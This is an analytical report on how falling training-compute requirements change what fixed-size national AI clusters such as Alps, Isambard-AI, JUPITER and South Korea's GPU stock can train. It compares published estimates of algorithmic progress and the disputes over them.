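# Falling training-compute requirements and what fixed-size national AI clusters can train

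## What a national cluster can train and what efficiency gains change

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers, by running a huge number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year as researchers find better methods and data. Several governments own or direct clusters of these chips. Most of these clusters are much smaller than those of the leading AI companies, and a state may be unable or unwilling to enlarge its own. Even if a state's cluster never grows, falling compute requirements should let it train better models over time.

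The model a fixed-size national cluster can train improves in absolute terms but falls further behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date. How much it improves and how far it falls behind depend on how much computation the cluster can deliver and how fast the training-compute requirement drops.

### The run budget

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. Most published estimates count only pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and leave out trial runs. For example, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* counts only the final run, but adds that OpenAI probably used more compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 if experiments are included.

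The FLOP that a cluster can deliver in one training run are its run budget:

run budget = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because parts fail.

Take a cluster of 10,000 H100s, the NVIDIA chip that led the AI build-out of 2023. The specification sheet from NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, but the figure carries an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page explains it: the value assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero, and without sparsity the speed is half. Ordinary training does not use that mode, so the usable peak is about 9.9e14 (that is, 9.9 × 10^14) FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation over 90 days, or 7.8 million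 seconds:

10,000 × 9.9e14 × 0.40 × 7.8e6 ≈ 3.1e25 FLOP

The 40% utilisation and the 90-day run are working assumptions, and total compute is proportional to each. A full year at the same utilisation would give about 1.25e26 FLOP. The H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a team that can train at the lower precision without losing quality could get up to 6.2e25 FLOP from the same chips in 90 days. This is a one-time gain, and the 16-bit figure is the more cautious estimate.

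The best public reference points for how good a model 3.1e25 FLOP could train come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a database of training runs. From the hardware and the length of the run, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2.1e25 FLOP to train, though it labels the estimate low-precision. The 10,000-chip cluster could deliver that much in 61 days. The largest run for which Epoch AI has a figure is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, which is 16 times the cluster's run budget and would take the cluster four years.

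These numbers are less certain than they look. Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which is 11 times the 21.6 million that 10,000 chips supply in 90 days, not 16 times. The two ratios differ because Epoch's two figures for Grok 4 imply that each chip averaged about 57% of its 16-bit peak. xAI may have reached a higher utilisation or done part of the work in 8-bit, or the estimates may be imprecise, since they rest on public statements by xAI that Epoch calls vague. Where a developer discloses even less, Epoch infers training compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in its own tests.

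Neither the developers nor Epoch have published training-compute figures for the closed frontier models of 2026, so the only estimates are informal guesses. A commenter under the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* used the same formula to estimate about 1e27 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Based on the chips Anthropic plausibly had, the commenter assumed 200,000 H100s or their equivalent running in 8-bit for three months at 40% utilisation. If that is right, the run used about 32 times the budget of the 10,000-chip cluster.

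### The size of real national clusters

The Swiss machine Alps is closest to the worked case. *A Research Infrastructure for science with extreme-scale data and computing needs*, from the Swiss national supercomputing centre (CSCS), lists 10,752 NVIDIA GH200 superchips, each combining a CPU with one H100-class GPU. CSCS rates the machine at 10 exaflops (1e19 FLOP per second) in BF16. Multiplying the chip count by 9.9e14 FLOP per second gives 1.06e19, so CSCS's rating roughly confirms the chip speed.

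Britain's Isambard-AI is about half as large. *System Specifications*, from BriCS, the Bristol centre that runs it, lists 168 GH200s in the first phase and 5,280 in the second. The University of Bristol's *Bristol is home to the world’s fastest university-based supercomputer* gives the same total of 5,448. Germany's JUPITER has 24,000 GH200s according to NVIDIA, which matches the roughly 6,000 nodes of four chips each in Jülich Supercomputing Centre's *FugakuNEXT 11th Application Seminar* (2025). JUPITER is only partly a national cluster, because EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, paid for it together with a federal and a regional ministry.

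South Korea instead buys chips and has commercial data centres host them. *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, records a purchase of 13,000 GPUs for about 1.46 trillion won (around $1.1 billion). A separate National AI Computing Center is due to hold 15,000 GPUs by 2028, but the government said at the groundbreaking that this number is a target and that it has not settled on a chip model (Money Today, 2026).

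| Cluster | Chips | Run budget (FLOP) | Days for a GPT-4-scale run | Chip count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 | 1.7e25 | 113 | BriCS |
| Worked case | 10,000 | 3.1e25 | 61 | – |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | 3.3e25 | 57 | CSCS |
| State purchase of 2025, South Korea | 13,000 | 4.0e25 | 47 | *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* |
| National AI Computing Center, South Korea (target for 2028) | 15,000 | 4.6e25 | 41 | Money Today |
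| JUPITER, Germany and EuroHPC | 24,000 | 7.4e25 | 26 | NVIDIA |

All the budgets are based on 9.9e14 FLOP per second per chip, 40% utilisation and a 90-day run. This underestimates South Korea's budget, because some of its chips are newer and faster. Every machine in the table could in principle train a GPT-4-scale model within four months and could exceed 1e25 FLOP, the threshold in European law, in a single run. None comes close to the compute used to train Grok 4. JUPITER falls short by a factor of about 7 and Isambard-AI by a factor of about 30.

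In practice the budgets are upper limits, because operators rarely give a full machine to one run. CSCS divides Alps into separate virtual clusters for the national weather service's forecasts, general scientific users and machine learning. Thirty-three research teams were among the first to get time on JUPITER. A project that held a tenth of that machine for 90 days would have 7.4e24 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train GPT-4. Power limits can also reduce the available compute. BriCS caps each Isambard-AI superchip at 660 watts for processor and GPU together, while NVIDIA rates an H100 alone at up to 700 watts, so the chips may not hold their peak speed through a long run.

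Korea's stock is the most scattered. Three cloud companies host the 13,000 GPUs. Asia Business Daily reports that in December 2025 the science ministry invited proposals for 4,336 of them, free for universities and at 5–10% of the market price for companies. Digital Today reports that 3,328 of the 9,704 further chips in the 2026 purchase go to the cloud companies for their own services. To train one model on the whole stock, the state would have to take the chips back from their users and then train across several sites. Training across sites may become easier. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that advances in distributed training will let many data centres act as one, and they worry about sites with as few as 5,000 chips jointly carrying out a large run.

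The assumption that a national cluster stays the same size may not hold. South Korea's government, for example, plans to deploy more than 50,000 GPUs across the national centre and the cloud companies, according to NVIDIA (2025). A fixed-size cluster is still worth studying because it isolates what better methods can do without new hardware.

### What makes training cheaper

The cost of training a model to a given standard can fall because chips give more computation per dollar, because better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed, or because the developer starts from a model someone else has already trained.

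Heim and Pilz give an example that combines the first two in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test set of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold drop. They report that the price-performance of AI hardware doubled about every two years over this period, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for this accuracy every nine months. Over four years, the first trend gives a factor of 4 and the second a factor of about 40. Multiplied together, they give 160, which is close enough to the observed 200 to suggest that the split is about right. A laboratory that kept its 2017 chips would have gained only the factor of about 40 from better algorithms.

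Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. A state benefits from this only if it buys new chips. A fixed cluster therefore has to mean the same chips, or at least the same total speed, because a state that held its number of GPUs or its yearly budget constant could still gain computing power by buying newer chips.

Better algorithms and data, by contrast, work on any chips. When they reduce the training compute needed to reach a fixed ability level, the reduction is an algorithmic efficiency gain. The state must still find out about the new methods, and frontier companies keep some of theirs secret.

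A developer with a fixed cluster can also reuse existing models, mainly in two ways. The first is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This usually takes far less compute than learning the same behaviour from raw text. The second is to start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and use the run budget to train it further. Heim and Pilz describe releasing parameters as an irreversible way for smaller actors to get past the compute barrier. The head start can be large. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of October 2026 reports that the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

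The FLOP figure for a distilled model, however, normally leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. Training requirements can therefore appear to fall steeply over time when part of the compute has only shifted to another company. Distillation still reduces the compute a national cluster needs, but only as long as stronger developers release their weights or sell access to their models' outputs.

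### Catch-up rate and halving time

Write C(A, t) for the least training compute with which anyone can reach ability level A at date t. The catch-up rate is the factor by which this quantity falls in a year, C(A, t) / C(A, t + 1 year), for a level that some model has already reached. The halving time expresses the same thing as a duration, the time in which C falls by half. With a halving time of h months,

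yearly factor = 2^(12/h)

If the compute needed for training halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8×, a year. If it halves every two months, it falls by 2^6, or 64×. The annual factor changes faster when the halving time is short. Shortening the halving time from eight months to six raises the factor only from 2.8× to 4×, but shortening it from three months to two raises it from 16× to 64×. Measured rates for language models differ enough for this to matter a good deal.

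Grok 4 took 16 times as much compute as the example cluster can supply, so the cluster could train a model of equal ability after the requirement halves four times. That would take 32 months if the halving time is eight months, and eight months if it is two. The wait could be shorter, because xAI may have used more compute than it needed. A two-month halving time, or a 64-fold reduction each year, might describe a particular period of progress, but it is hard to believe it would last. Three years at that rate would cut Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP to about 2e21, which 10,000 H100s could complete in eight minutes.

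The halving time also affects how long a training run should last. A team largely commits to its methods on the first day, so a longer run delivers more FLOP but uses older methods. Suppose the state wants the best model it can have by a set date. A run of L months delivers FLOP in proportion to L, but it has to start L months before the date, with methods that are weaker by a factor of 2^(L/h), where h is the halving time in months. The ratio L / 2^(L/h) peaks at L = h / ln 2, or about 1.44 halving times. That is eleven and a half months at the slow rate and just under three at the fast one, so the 90 days of the worked case suit the fast rate but are short for the slow one. Epoch AI has used a model of this general kind to estimate the longest training time that makes sense for frontier developers. Those developers gain more from waiting because their chips and budgets improve along with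 their methods, so a fixed cluster, where only the methods improve, can reasonably run for longer.

The catch-up rate does not directly measure progress at the frontier, which is the rise in the highest ability that any model has. Much of that rise comes from leading developers training with more compute. According to Epoch's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. Followers have an easier task because they know the level is attainable, can read whatever the leaders publish, and can distil from the leaders' models. A team attempting something that no model has done has no stronger model to distil from. Compute requirements for old abilities are therefore likely to fall faster than methods at the frontier improve, so it would be a mistake to treat a measured catch-up rate as the speed of AI progress in general.

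### Better every year and further behind

Heim and Pilz separate two effects of cheaper training: the access effect, which over time reduces the investment needed to reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect, which increases the performance a given investment yields. The owner of a fixed cluster gains from both, but so do other developers. In Heim and Pilz's basic model, all actors share the same improvements and hold their investment constant, so every developer's performance improves but their ranking stays the same.

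In practice, frontier developers have increased their investment. The example cluster's 3.1e25 FLOP is 1.5 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and a sixteenth of that used for Grok 4. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, compares data centres by how many GPT-4-scale runs they could complete in a month. The largest site could manage more than 20 in December 2025, and he expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 by the end of 2027. The example cluster manages about one every two months at both dates, so its disadvantage in raw computation would grow from roughly 40-fold to roughly 450-fold in two years. According to later figures in Epoch's *Trends in AI*, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 already equals 1.5 million H100s, or 150 times the example cluster.

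Performance ceilings and open weights both narrow the gap. Heim and Pilz note that many applications have a ceiling (software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s), and near a ceiling the leader's extra compute improves performance only slightly. But leaders may keep their best methods to themselves, which would give the fixed cluster a smaller share of the efficiency gains than the simple model assumes.

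Whether absolute capability or relative position matters depends on what the state wants the model for. A system that translates court records or finds a certain class of software flaw works regardless of what the best model elsewhere can do, so the absolute gain matters. In trading, or any other contest where a slightly better model earns most of the reward, only relative position matters. Better algorithms alone will not improve that position while the leaders have the same algorithms and a growing stock of chips.

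## Estimates from language-model records, 2012 to 2023

Policy papers often put the fall in training requirements at "about 3× a year". The figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Epoch AI. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, calls it the canonical paper on the subject but argues that the rate has been 16× to 60× a year since 2023.

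Ho and colleagues describe an earlier measurement based on image classifiers. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented open-source classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold over the seven years to 2019, halving every 15 months. Retraining a decade of language models would cost far more, and Ho and colleagues used published test scores instead. Erdil and Besiroglu had already done this for image classifiers in 2022 and estimated a halving time of nine months.

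### The records and the fitted law

The dataset covers more than 400 language models from about 200 papers. For 231 of them, Ho and colleagues had a test score, a publication date, the number of parameters and the amount of training text. The scores come from WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and from Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. In each test, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) at every point in a passage. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Papers usually report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A model that always split its probability evenly among 20 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 20. These tests are narrow, but researchers reported scores on them throughout the period,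 so early and late models can be compared on the same scale.

The analysis starts from a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as a model and its training data grow:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited data. A and B set how large these errors are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

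This law describes one family of models and has no place for better methods. Ho and colleagues therefore added time. In slightly simplified notation:

L = E + A·e^(−ut) / N^α + B·e^(−vt) / D^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and u and v are the rates at which better methods reduce the two errors when N and D are fixed. A later model therefore performs as if it were larger or had been trained on more text.

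Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. In their preferred version, A and B differ between the three tests, while the exponents and time trends are the same for all three. They dropped E because they could not estimate it reliably from the data.

### From a time trend to a halving time

One year of progress multiplies the data error by e^(−v). A developer with the old methods could get the same reduction by multiplying D by e^(v/β). Progress is therefore worth a growth in data at the rate v/β a year and, by the same reasoning, a growth in parameters at the rate u/α. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up:

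halving time = ln 2 / (u/α + v/β)

The preprint gives u = 0.004, α = 0.068, v = 0.036 and β = 0.040. The combined rate, u/α + v/β, is 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96 a year, so the halving time is 0.693 / 0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The paper's figure of 8.4 months differs slightly because it is the median of many refits on random resamples of the data. A halving time of eight months corresponds to 2.8× a year, which people round to 3×.

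In this example nearly all the gain comes from the data term, but that split is unreliable because neither u nor v is distinguishable from zero on its own. Refits that give a high estimate for one give a low estimate for the other, and only their combined effect is almost always positive.

The estimated efficiency gain depends on the fitted exponents, which describe how strongly loss responds to scale. A year of better methods lowers perplexity by only about 10%, but loss responds so weakly to scale that a developer using the old methods would need nearly three times the compute to get the same reduction. If loss responds more strongly to scale than estimated, the efficiency gain is smaller.

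### Why the published intervals differ

The preprint's abstract gives an interval of 5 to 14 months around the eight-month figure. Ho and colleagues give 2 to 22 months in the version they published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The two abstracts quote different things:

| Halving time in months | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula, median | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Preferred formula, 95% interval | 4.5–14.3 | 2.4–14.8 |
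| Several formulas pooled, median | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Several formulas pooled, 95% interval | 1.5–17.6 | 0.9–24.6 |
| Interval in the abstract | 5–14 (preferred, 95%) | 2–22 (pooled, 90%) |

Between the versions, Ho and colleagues rechecked the data and corrected errors, which changed the results somewhat. They also switched from pooling the ten best-performing fits, several of which could be variants of the same formula, to pooling the best fit of each different formula. But most of the apparent widening comes from the abstract's switch from reporting one formula's result in the preprint to reporting the pooled result in the NeurIPS version.

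The wider interval, about 1.5× to 64× a year, is the better guide because nobody knows which formula is right. Ho and colleagues are themselves sceptical of the high end.

Ho and colleagues also compared models directly, without a formula, by tracking how much compute later models used to score about as well as a given older one. In the preprint, the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, halved every 5.9 months, and the compute needed to match NVIDIA's Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months. The corrected data in the NeurIPS version give halving times of 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 months for ALiBi, another transformer. They put little weight on these estimates because each is based on a handful of models. Still, this comparison is the closest the paper comes to measuring the catch-up rate, and the corrected estimates imply about 1.7× to 2× a year rather than 3×.

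Contaminated scores seem to be a smaller problem. About 13% of the models had been trained on the benchmark's test text. Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to the 85% that had been trained on the benchmark's training portion but not its test text. They got a halving time of 5.7 months, close to the 6.1 months for the full dataset.

### The share of progress due to compute

Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the improvement in language models to larger models and more training data, and 5–40% to better algorithms. They calculate these shares with Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. For example, scale accounts for 93% of the improvement from an early transformer of 2018 (the design behind nearly all current language models) to GPT-3, and better algorithms account for 7%. When the comparison starts from a recurrent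 network of 2012 instead, better algorithms account for 19%.

These shares are compatible with a 3× yearly gain because training compute grew faster, doubling about every six months. Extrapolating the fitted trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold efficiency gain, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. A cluster of constant size would have missed that growth in physical compute.

The 22,000-fold figure is doubtful. Ho and colleagues never saw a saving of even 10,000-fold in their data, and they warn that some recent methods may give little or no benefit at small scales. The transformer may be an example. They estimate its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2× for a run of 1e25 FLOP and 6.6× for a run of 1e22 FLOP. This gain is how many times more compute older designs would need to match the transformer. The difference is small and well within the error, but their formula assumes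 that a year of progress gives the same benefit at every scale.

### Compute and methods rose together

Developers adopted better methods and larger budgets in the same years, so their effects are hard to separate. This alone would only make the estimate noisy. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the fit also assumes all developers in a given year have equally good methods, when some have better methods than others. If the quality of a developer's methods also affects how much data or compute it uses, the estimate is biased, which is a more serious problem than noise.

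The bias can make the estimated rate of progress, v/β, too low or too high. If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, their low losses make data look more powerful than it is, so the estimate of β is too high and the rate too low. But if a developer with better methods can lead the market on a modest dataset, it has no reason to gather more. Data then looks less powerful than it is, so the estimate of β is too low and the rate too high.

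Whitfill tested how large the effect could be by simulating losses for the dataset sizes and dates in the original data, with a true rate of 45% a year. The fit returned 16.5% when he set the correlation between hidden quality and dataset size to 0.5, and 93% when he set it to −0.5. He cautions that these figures depend on how much hidden quality he assumed.

His evidence on the actual direction is the exponent β, which is around 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Taken at face value, this means the fit overstates progress by a factor of nine. Dividing the worked example's growth rate of 0.96 a year by nine gives about 0.11. Compute requirements would then fall by only about 10% a year and take six and a half years to halve.

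A halving time of over six years is probably too pessimistic. The 0.37 comes from a law that includes the irreducible loss E, and a curve that levels off at a floor needs a larger exponent to fit the same points. Ho and colleagues tried adding E and found similar exponents, but their estimate of E was near zero, so this does little to settle the question. They also note that their fit implies an exponent of about 0.05 for loss against compute, close to the 0.048 that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020. The long halving time is also hard to reconcile with the direct comparisons, in which requirements halved in at most a year and a half. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

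Anson Ho, the paper's first author, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and declines to endorse 3× or any other specific number. His best guess for current progress is still faster than 3×, at about 10× a year with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, counting all training compute and improvements in data.

### Similar numbers for different things

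Other estimates seem to support the eight-month figure. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, Steven Byrnes, who writes on AI safety, compares Epoch AI's estimate with two others. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guesses about 4× a year, or a halving every six months. Gundlach and colleagues, in a study of the prices of open models, estimate about 3× a year, or a halving every seven and a half months.

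Byrnes argues that the agreement among these estimates is a coincidence. Ho and colleagues measured the compute needed to predict a fixed set of texts. Amodei described savings seen from inside a laboratory, and Byrnes suspects he counted some of them twice. Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running a model of a given quality. Byrnes attributes the fall in that cost mostly to developers distilling ever better large models into small ones. He is right that the price study cannot confirm a training estimate, because a developer could make a model much cheaper to run without making it any cheaper to train from scratch.

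He also doubts that the eight-month figure reflects steady invention. If the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale, developers who switch to transformers once and then keep scaling up will seem to gain efficiency every year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments that support this reading, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes from them that it is a mistake to treat progress as a plain multiplier on compute. The original records can't settle the question, because when Ho and colleagues fitted only the non-transformer models, the central estimate was 8.8 months but the interval was wide enough to include no progress at all.

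Pretraining loss also does not capture much of what makes a current model useful. In post-training, developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason step by step, which can greatly improve its programming or mathematics. Epoch AI says in its summary of the paper that the estimate does not account for these gains. Ho and colleagues also excluded distilled models from the dataset. For both reasons, 3× a year could understate how fast the requirement falls for a practical ability such as writing working code. However, post-training also uses compute, and developers publish too little about how much they use for anyone to subtract it reliably.

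### Repeating an old frontier run

The records are most useful for a training run that the state's cluster can already complete. The example cluster could repeat GPT-4's training run in 61 days using the methods of 2023. If compute requirements kept halving every eight months, training a model that predicts text equally well would take under three days after three years of progress. If they halved every 22 months, the slow end of the NeurIPS interval, it would take about 20 days. The cluster can complete the run at either rate, so the rate only affects how much cluster time is left for other work.

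The uncertainty matters far more for a run beyond the cluster's compute budget. The four halvings needed to bring Grok 4 within that budget would take 32 months at the central estimate, more than seven years at the slow end, and about 26 years if Whitfill's factor of nine were right. A government therefore cannot use this evidence to predict the year in which it could train a Grok 4-level model.

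Most of the records also come from small training runs. About 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4e17 and 1e22 FLOP. The example cluster would finish a run of 1e22 FLOP in 42 minutes, and GPT-4 used about 2,000 times that much compute. Applying the eight-month figure to a national training run therefore assumes that a trend among small models holds for much larger ones.

One real repetition, cited by Byrnes, does fit the trend. Nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy puts its training cost at $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. That is a 600-fold fall in price, or one halving every nine months. But the fall reflects cheaper computation as well as better methods, and Karpathy trained on a carefully filtered collection of educational text that did not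 exist in 2019.

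## Estimates from benchmark scores of recent models

The records behind the 3× figure end in 2023 and barely reflect post-training, where developers have since put much of their effort. Newer studies therefore measure ability by benchmark scores, the share of questions or tasks a model gets right on a standard test. Their central estimates range from about 3× to 60× a year, and much of that spread comes from differences in which models each study compares and whose compute it counts.

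Within a year or two, the best models score near 100% on a benchmark, and it can no longer measure improvement in later models. A benchmark hard enough for the models of 2025 would have given most models of 2023 a score near zero. To track compute requirements over several years, a study has to combine many benchmarks or find one on which neither the weakest nor the strongest models score near 0% or 100%.

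### One scale for 38 tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine tests. (Anson Ho also led the 2024 study of text prediction.) They took 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks, nearly all from 2023 or later, and fitted one formula to all of them:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 that equals 50% when C equals D. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put those benchmarks on one scale. If many models score 90% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the fit can estimate the gap in difficulty, and a later model tested only on the harder one can still be placed on the scale. The zero point is arbitrarily set at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an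 older test of common-sense reasoning. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60, GPT-4.5's is 2.09 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The capability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year.

A single capability score does not show a model's strengths and weaknesses in particular skills. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, do better on a programming benchmark than their overall score predicts, and worse on a test of recognising places from pictures. The compute a state needs for a particular skill may therefore fall faster or slower than the compute needed for overall capability.

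The next step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the capability gained when compute grows, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability C with e^(Δb/k) times less compute.

Fitting this line to all models at once would run into the trouble that Whitfill and others found in the older records, because compute and methods rose together. Ho and colleagues avoid it by estimating k inside model families, whose members share one training recipe and differ in scale. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta: LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. With k fixed, each model's b follows from its capability and its compute. Among frontier models, with distilled ones left out, b rose by 0.297 a year:

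e^(0.297 / 0.168) = e^1.77 ≈ 6

Compute requirements thus fall about 6× a year, halving every four to five months. The 0.297 is also the yearly gain of a developer whose compute never grows. The frontier gains 0.55 units a year, so an owner of a fixed cluster who kept up with the best methods would improve at a little over half the frontier's pace.

### Why the range runs from 1× to 50×

The three families disagree about k, and the result is very sensitive to it:

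| Family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50×) |

A lower k raises the estimate in two ways. Extra compute explains less of the rise in capability, which leaves more of the rise to attribute to better methods. The calculation then divides that larger share by the smaller k, inside an exponent. Lowering k from 0.20 to 0.12 raises the estimate from 4× to 20×. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure than of the other two, but they found no good reason to drop it. The headline estimate of 6× depends on twelve models from one company.

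They also estimated k without grouping models into families, using every model with a known training compute. This gave a k of 0.22 and a fall in required compute of 2.7× a year (1.1–6.5×). That rate is probably too low, because the estimate attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. A regression that fits compute and a time trend together gives 20× a year (7–40×), about seven times as high, although both fits use a wide set of models.

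An appendix compares models directly instead of using the formula for compute. Within a band of capability 0.3 units wide, it starts with the first model and then tracks each later model that used less compute than any before it. Across ten bands, the compute required fell by between 2× and 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. The two largest falls, 400× and 300×, come from neighbouring bands that share most of their range and probably many of their models. In the two highest bands, which were closest to the frontier at the time, the fall was 2× a year.

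Part of the measured fall may not reflect progress. At k = 0.168, a band 0.3 units wide spans a factor of six in compute, so a later model at the bottom of the band could need a sixth of the compute of an earlier one at the top, even if both used identical methods. Release timing also causes errors. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that one-month difference to a year gives a fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. Ho and colleagues treat the direct method as a sanity check and trust their 6× estimate somewhat more.

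### Following the cheapest model at each score

Aaron Scher of MIRI, by contrast, argues that the direct comparison should be the main method because it is easy to understand and does not depend on twelve Llama models. It also comes closest to measuring the catch-up rate itself.

Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Intelligence Index, which was then an average of ten benchmarks, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. At every fifth point on the index, he selected the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through their compute and release dates. The models date from March 2023 to September 2025, and twelve score levels had enough models to fit a line.

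The median of the twelve slopes, a 16-fold fall a year, is a safer summary than the weighted mean. Scher chose the weights by judgement, and they give a mean of 57×, which he rounds to 60×. The mean is higher mainly because of one level, a score of 45, where the fitted fall is 30,000× a year. Without that level, the same weights give about 25×. The line at 45 begins with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later on much less compute, and methods almost certainly did not improve tenfold in that week. The slope stays very steep even without Grok 3, but the line covers only seven months, which is too short for a reliable yearly rate.

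Tracking the model trained with the least compute also favors underestimates. If Epoch's estimate for a model is far too low, that model sets the trend, whereas an estimate that is too high usually has no effect. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× because of a couple of database errors, which he then corrected. When he kept only the compute estimates that Epoch rates as confident, the median fell to 13× and the weighted mean to 47×.

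The lines for the lowest score levels make the fall in training compute look steeper than it was. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index, but it counts as the first model to reach 5, 10, 15 and 20 because the weaker models before it lack either a score or a compute estimate. The lines at those levels therefore start from a model that used more compute than the score required.

As a check, Scher compared two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. With 10% added for post-training, its training compute comes to 1.1 × 6 × 72e9 × 18e12, or 8.6e24 FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later and activates only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. It scores higher and took 7.8e23 FLOP to train, an eleventh as much, which is equivalent to a fall of about 46× a year. This catch-up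 within one company was real and very fast, but Scher chose the pair partly because both models were near the efficiency frontier when they came out.

Overall, he expects a fall of about 20× over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. This is more cautious than the title of his post.

### Shah's objections and the rerun

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, disputed the result in a public exchange with Scher. He first argued that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove it. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute, so later models could easily match them with less compute. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean dropped from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah conceded that his claim was wrong, but he still thought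 the drop was large for the removal of two models.

His broader point, which the rerun does not settle, is that matching Grok or Llama may be much easier than matching GPT, Claude or Gemini, and that one average describes neither task well. The data are skewed towards the easier task because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little for good compute estimates. Scher gave the example of OpenAI's o1, which reached Grok 3's level earlier and plausibly with less compute. Had o1 been in the data, the line at that level would have started lower and fallen more slowly. Shah expects missing models to push the estimate down more often than up, so the net direction is unclear. A state planning to match a particular past model would want to know whether that model used compute efficiently.

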